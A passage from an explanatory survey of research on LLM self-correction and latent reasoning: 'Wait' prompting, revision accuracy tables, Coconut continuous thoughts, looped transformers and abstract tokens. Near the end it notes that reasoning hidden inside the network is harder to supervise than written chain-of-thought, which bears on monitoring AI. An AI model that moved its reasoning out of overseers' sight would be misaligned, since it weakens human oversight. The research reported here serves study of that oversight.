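Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3%, without any training. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, went from 12% correct to 87%, slightly above its score with reasoning on. Tsui also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Very few of these examples were about mathematics, but the model improved on mathematics too, so it had probably learned a general habit of checking.

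These results exaggerate how much "Wait" would help in practice. Every answer in the test contains a planted error, so a model that always doubts itself never changes a right answer to a wrong one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where some answers were right, forcing a base model to write "Wait" made it less accurate. The blind spot also accounts for only some of the errors that models make naturally. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

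*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports a related effect. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, corrected more errors when the researchers relabelled the text containing the errors as tool output.

### Measurements from 2026

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested unaided revision in five more recent models. In one test, SAT, the model must find true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Another test, BBEH, is a mix of difficult reasoning tasks, and the table uses its multiple-choice questions. The repair and spoiling rates are calculated from the paper's counts of changed answers.

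| Model and test | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |

So the broad claim that models can't correct their own reasoning no longer holds, at least where answers are easy to check. The gains are less certain elsewhere, and Gemini's one-point rise on BBEH was not statistically significant. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while reasoning towards its first answer, leaving less for a revision to fix. They did not compare revision with voting.

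A higher score after self-correction doesn't always mean that a model can recognise its errors. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, although it corrected only 17% of its wrong answers and changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. When a model starts with so few right answers, even fairly indiscriminate changes can raise its score.

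Outside feedback doesn't guarantee a correction either. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten AI agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents tried to check their finished work in 99.5% of cases, and when a check indicated an error, it was correct 93% of the time. But the checks missed many errors, and the agents repaired only about half of those they found. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool to check the web links in their answers. GPT-5.1 ended with 0.6% dead links, but GPT-5-nano ended with 7.5% because it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

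### Where the ability comes from

Some ability to correct errors comes from pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave reasoning with planted errors to copies of the open model OLMo-2 saved during pretraining. The copies could already correct some of the errors, and later copies did better. On one programming task, the model learned to point out errors before it learned to fix them. The researchers were surprised to see this in models trained on ordinary web text.

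Base models seldom use this ability unprompted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a pretrained model reflected on its own work in only about 0.6% of cases on competition mathematics. The rate varies between models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 Base already showed a fair amount of reflection, including the words "wait" and "aha", before the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Reflection was more common after that training, but it did not necessarily make answers more accurate.

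Reinforcement learning makes checking more frequent. In *Logic-RL* (2025), words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more common over 1,800 training steps, without the sudden jump that DeepSeek reported for "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracked "wait" through pretraining and later training and concluded that a well-known example of the word emerging during reinforcement learning was an isolated case.

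It is less clear what later training has to include. *First Try Matters* (2025) trained two models on solutions in which the written reflection either corrected a mistake or confirmed a right answer. Solutions with corrections were no more useful for training than those with confirmations, and training on more reflection mainly improved the models' first answers. These results fit poorly with Tsui's view that models need training examples in which errors are corrected, but Tsui measured recovery from planted errors, which can improve without much effect on ordinary accuracy.

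The ability to self-correct therefore seems to come from both stages. Pretraining teaches a model to recognise and fix some errors in text, while later training affects how often it checks its own work and whether it leaves right answers alone. Tsui's results suggest that later training can also suppress correction, because the instruction-tuning examples he examined were almost all polished answers. Pretraining text may add to the problem, since writers usually remove their mistakes before publishing.

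## Trials of reasoning inside the network

Written reasoning, voting and self-correction all give a model more computation by having it write more words. Many of those words only make the text fluent, yet the model uses about as much computation on each of them as on the few that decide the answer. Several groups have therefore tried to let a model compute for longer without writing. Extra computation often helps by itself, so the fairest comparison is with an ordinary model that uses the same amount, but many published gains come from weaker comparisons.

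### Feeding the hidden state back

A transformer's last layer produces a list of numbers at each position, called the hidden state. Normally the model uses it only to choose a token, which then goes back into the first layer. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) skipped this choice in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, uses the hidden state $h_t$ as the input after position $t$, in place of the numbers that represent a chosen token. They call each state used this way a continuous thought. In principle, it could keep several possible next steps open, which a single word can't do.

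GPT-2 was trained in stages, starting with solutions that had every step written out. In the next stage, one or two continuous thoughts replaced the first written step, and the model learned to predict the rest of the solution. Each later stage replaced another step, until only the answer was in words. The loss did not cover the continuous thoughts, so they only had to help predict the text that followed, not encode the deleted words.

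One test used school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Another used ProsQA, which lists invented facts such as "every dax is a wug". The model has to find a route through a network of categories to work out which of two categories something belongs to.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| All steps written | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, identical pause markers instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
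| Same stages, nothing in place of deleted steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

The version with pause markers is the closest to an equal-compute baseline. It also processes extra positions, but it doesn't feed each position's final state into the first layer of the next. Feeding the state back therefore added ten points on GSM8K and almost nothing on ProsQA, where the staged training accounts for nearly all the improvement. Without the stages, Coconut did no better than a model trained only on answers, so its training depended on written reasoning.

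Hao and colleagues thought that Coconut solved ProsQA by exploring several routes at once. In one example, the most probable category after the first thought had a probability of 0.33, but after the second thought a category on a different branch had 0.87. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of pattern in a model that uses pause markers and has no feedback. Removing the thoughts from a trained Coconut model barely changed its ProsQA score, which fell from 98.0% to 97.8%. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports similar results with pretrained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The final answer was already the most probable one before the first thought, so the model had apparently worked it out in a single pass over the question.

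The thoughts do matter on arithmetic. Removing them cut Coconut's score from 35.7% to 7.7% in Aswal and colleagues' experiment. Part of that drop probably came from the unfamiliar format, since even a model trained only on answers scored 16.5%. But more thoughts don't necessarily mean more reasoning. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut scored 32.65% on mathematics problems with either six or 21 thoughts.

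Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped Llama 3 8B's continuous thoughts between exam questions. The model's accuracy stayed at 61%, whereas swapping its written reasoning lowered accuracy from 63% to 43%. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers had trained the model to use continuous thoughts on a logic task, not on exam questions.

### Running the same layers again

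A looped model gets more computation by running a block of layers several times before it predicts each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the prediction. Each run of the block updates a state $s$:

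$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}),$$

where $R$ is the block, $e$ is the processed input and $s_0$ is random. With 32 runs, the text passes through 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

The model trained by next-token prediction on 800 billion tokens, including some instruction data. The number of loops varied at random around an average of about 32, so that the model would work at different depths. To save memory, the training program calculated updates through only the last eight loops. The first two large runs failed. In one, the state became almost identical for every token in a text. In the other, the model learned to predict without using the state, and its predictions were as good after one loop as after 32. The researchers fixed these problems by changing how the layers rescale their numbers and lowering the learning rate.

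When it also wrote out its working, the finished model solved 35% to 42% of GSM8K problems at 32 loops, depending on how strictly the answers were marked, and none at one loop. The one-loop score is not very informative, because the model had rarely been trained with so few loops. After training on the same 180 billion tokens, a version trained to run the block only once scored about 2% and the looped model scored 10%, but the looped model had used many times the computation. The finished model took nearly as much computation per token to train as an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, yet on most standard tests it roughly matched an early 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which had trained on more text.

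In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each model runs its whole stack of layers four times. It makes a prediction after every pass, and a small gate estimates whether to stop there. Training averages the losses from all the passes, weighted by the gate's probabilities, and discourages the gate from always selecting the last pass. They began with eight passes but cut them to four when the loss became unstable.

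The smaller Ouro model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 78.9% on GSM8K against 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, but 67.4% against 73.2% on the MMLU exam questions. Its four passes through those parameters take at least as much computation as one pass through 4 billion, so it saves memory but not computation. The two models were also trained on different data, and Ouro's included many worked solutions.

A smaller experiment did keep computation equal across networks. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to work out nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, without writing any steps. Every network in the table applies 12 layers in total.

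| Network | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 different layers, run once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |

The ordinary network could represent anything the looped ones could, by learning several copies of the same layers. The researchers suggest that it did worse on long expressions because it had to learn the procedure separately at each depth. Looping did not help networks memorise invented biographies, though. They stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops.

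Looped models don't keep improving when they run for more passes than they did in training. A version of the larger Ouro model, trained on worked reasoning, scored 70% on the AIME 2024 competition problems with three passes, 65% with four and 39% with eight. Reinforcement learning brought no clear gain either, partly because the standard software for fast generation of attempts is built for models with a fixed number of layers.

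### What a loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the trade-off by training 116 models that ran part of their network one, two, four or eight times. All of them applied 20 layers per token. The researchers extended the DeepMind scaling formula to

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta},$$

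where $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters used once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ counts those in the loop and $r$ is the number of runs. If $\varphi$ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones, and if it were 0, repeating would achieve nothing. They measured 0.46. Four runs therefore make the looped parameters worth about 1.9 times their number, at four times the computation. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion. Adding parallel channels between loops raised $\varphi$ to 0.65. Calculating updates through only the last few loops, as Geiping and colleagues did, lowered it to 0.38.

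For the same amount of computation, adding new layers improves text prediction more than repeating existing ones (looping), but the results differ on reasoning tests. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of depth, and that on simple reasoning tasks, depth from looping had 1.19 times the effect of depth from new layers. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that at equal depth, looped models do about as well as ordinary ones on reasoning but much worse on memorisation. A model can therefore have a higher pretraining loss than another and still reason as well, because much of the loss depends on remembered facts.

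By September 2026, researchers had extended these formulas to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. One example is *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), which treats the benefit of looping as bounded. The looped language models described here have at most 3.5 billion parameters. Leading developers publish little about their architectures, so it is unclear whether any frontier model uses loops.

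Looping has practical drawbacks. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each added loop delays every token and, in standard software, also multiplies the memory needed for earlier text. Ouro avoided most of the extra memory use during generation by keeping only the records from the last loop. Hidden reasoning is also harder to supervise. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

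### Tokens that aren't words

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, kept the usual process of choosing one token at a time but gave models 64 new tokens with no meaning. Before answering, the model writes up to 128 of these, a method the researchers call Abstract Chain-of-Thought. Each chosen token goes back into the first layer, as a written word would. They used instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained them as follows:

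1. The model receives a question, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens (random at first) and the answer. The abstract tokens can draw on the written solution but the answer can't, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the abstract tokens.
2. The model generates abstract tokens from the question alone and trains on them together with the correct answer. The researchers alternate these two steps three times.
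3. Reinforcement learning rewards strings that lead to good answers, as judged by another model.

On the MATH500 problems, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% when it reasoned in a new vocabulary, using 144 tokens per problem, including the answer. The same model scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens after training on written reasoning, and 78.6% with a similar number of identical pause tokens in place of the new vocabulary. The pause-token version used about as much computation to answer, but it had no reinforcement learning. A stronger baseline, trained to drop its written steps gradually, reached 88.6% with 169 tokens, so the new vocabulary may have added only about two points.

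The abstract tokens carry information. Shuffling them lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, about what the model scored before any of this training. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, however, the model generated 3,438 tokens per problem, of which at most 128 could be abstract. It must therefore have written most of its output in ordinary text, probably including much of the working.

### Small recursive puzzle solvers

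Two small networks from 2025 learned to solve some reasoning puzzles through repeated computation, without any training on language. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, by Guan Wang and colleagues, has 27 million parameters in two modules that update at different speeds. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model replaced the two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters. Both models start from random parameters, train directly on puzzles such as Sudoku and ARC grids, and revise a draft answer over many passes. The smaller model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 in its developer's tests, competitive with much larger language models at the time.

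ARC Prize disputed the explanation for the first model's success. In its August 2025 analysis, an ordinary transformer of the same size that also revised its answers repeatedly did nearly as well as the two-speed design. Much of the performance came from training on the worked examples from the test puzzles, along with many altered copies of them. Repeated revision was useful, but these networks can't answer a question in words, and they need new training for each kind of puzzle.

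### Unwritten reasoning in ordinary models

Ordinary pretraining also seems to produce some reasoning that models don't write out. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, accuracy rose with depth in pretrained models both with and without loops. But models trained on star graphs could discover plans of only a few steps without writing out their reasoning.

Pretraining may also discourage models from representing several options at once. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested a method that feeds a model a weighted blend of its likely next tokens instead of a single token. In both a base model and a reasoning model, the internal states were almost the same as if the model had received only its top choice, partly because one token usually had nearly all the probability and so made up most of the blend. Small networks trained from scratch with continuous thoughts did represent several options at once.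 They also depended on those thoughts, and a four-layer network's score fell from 96% to 16% without them. The researchers suggest that next-token prediction trains a network to commit to a single token in its last layers.

The looped models are the best evidence about what one-pass prediction leaves out. They learn mainly from the same next-token objective as ordinary models, so their advantage on long calculations at equal computation points to a limit in the architecture rather than the objective. An ordinary network can apply a rule only as many times as it has layers that have learned it, while a looped network can reuse one learned rule on every pass. Coconut and Abstract Chain-of-Thought don't bear on the objective in the same way, because both learned from written solutions. Coconut's continuous thoughts helped most on GSM8K, but the same small model still did better there when it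 wrote out its steps.
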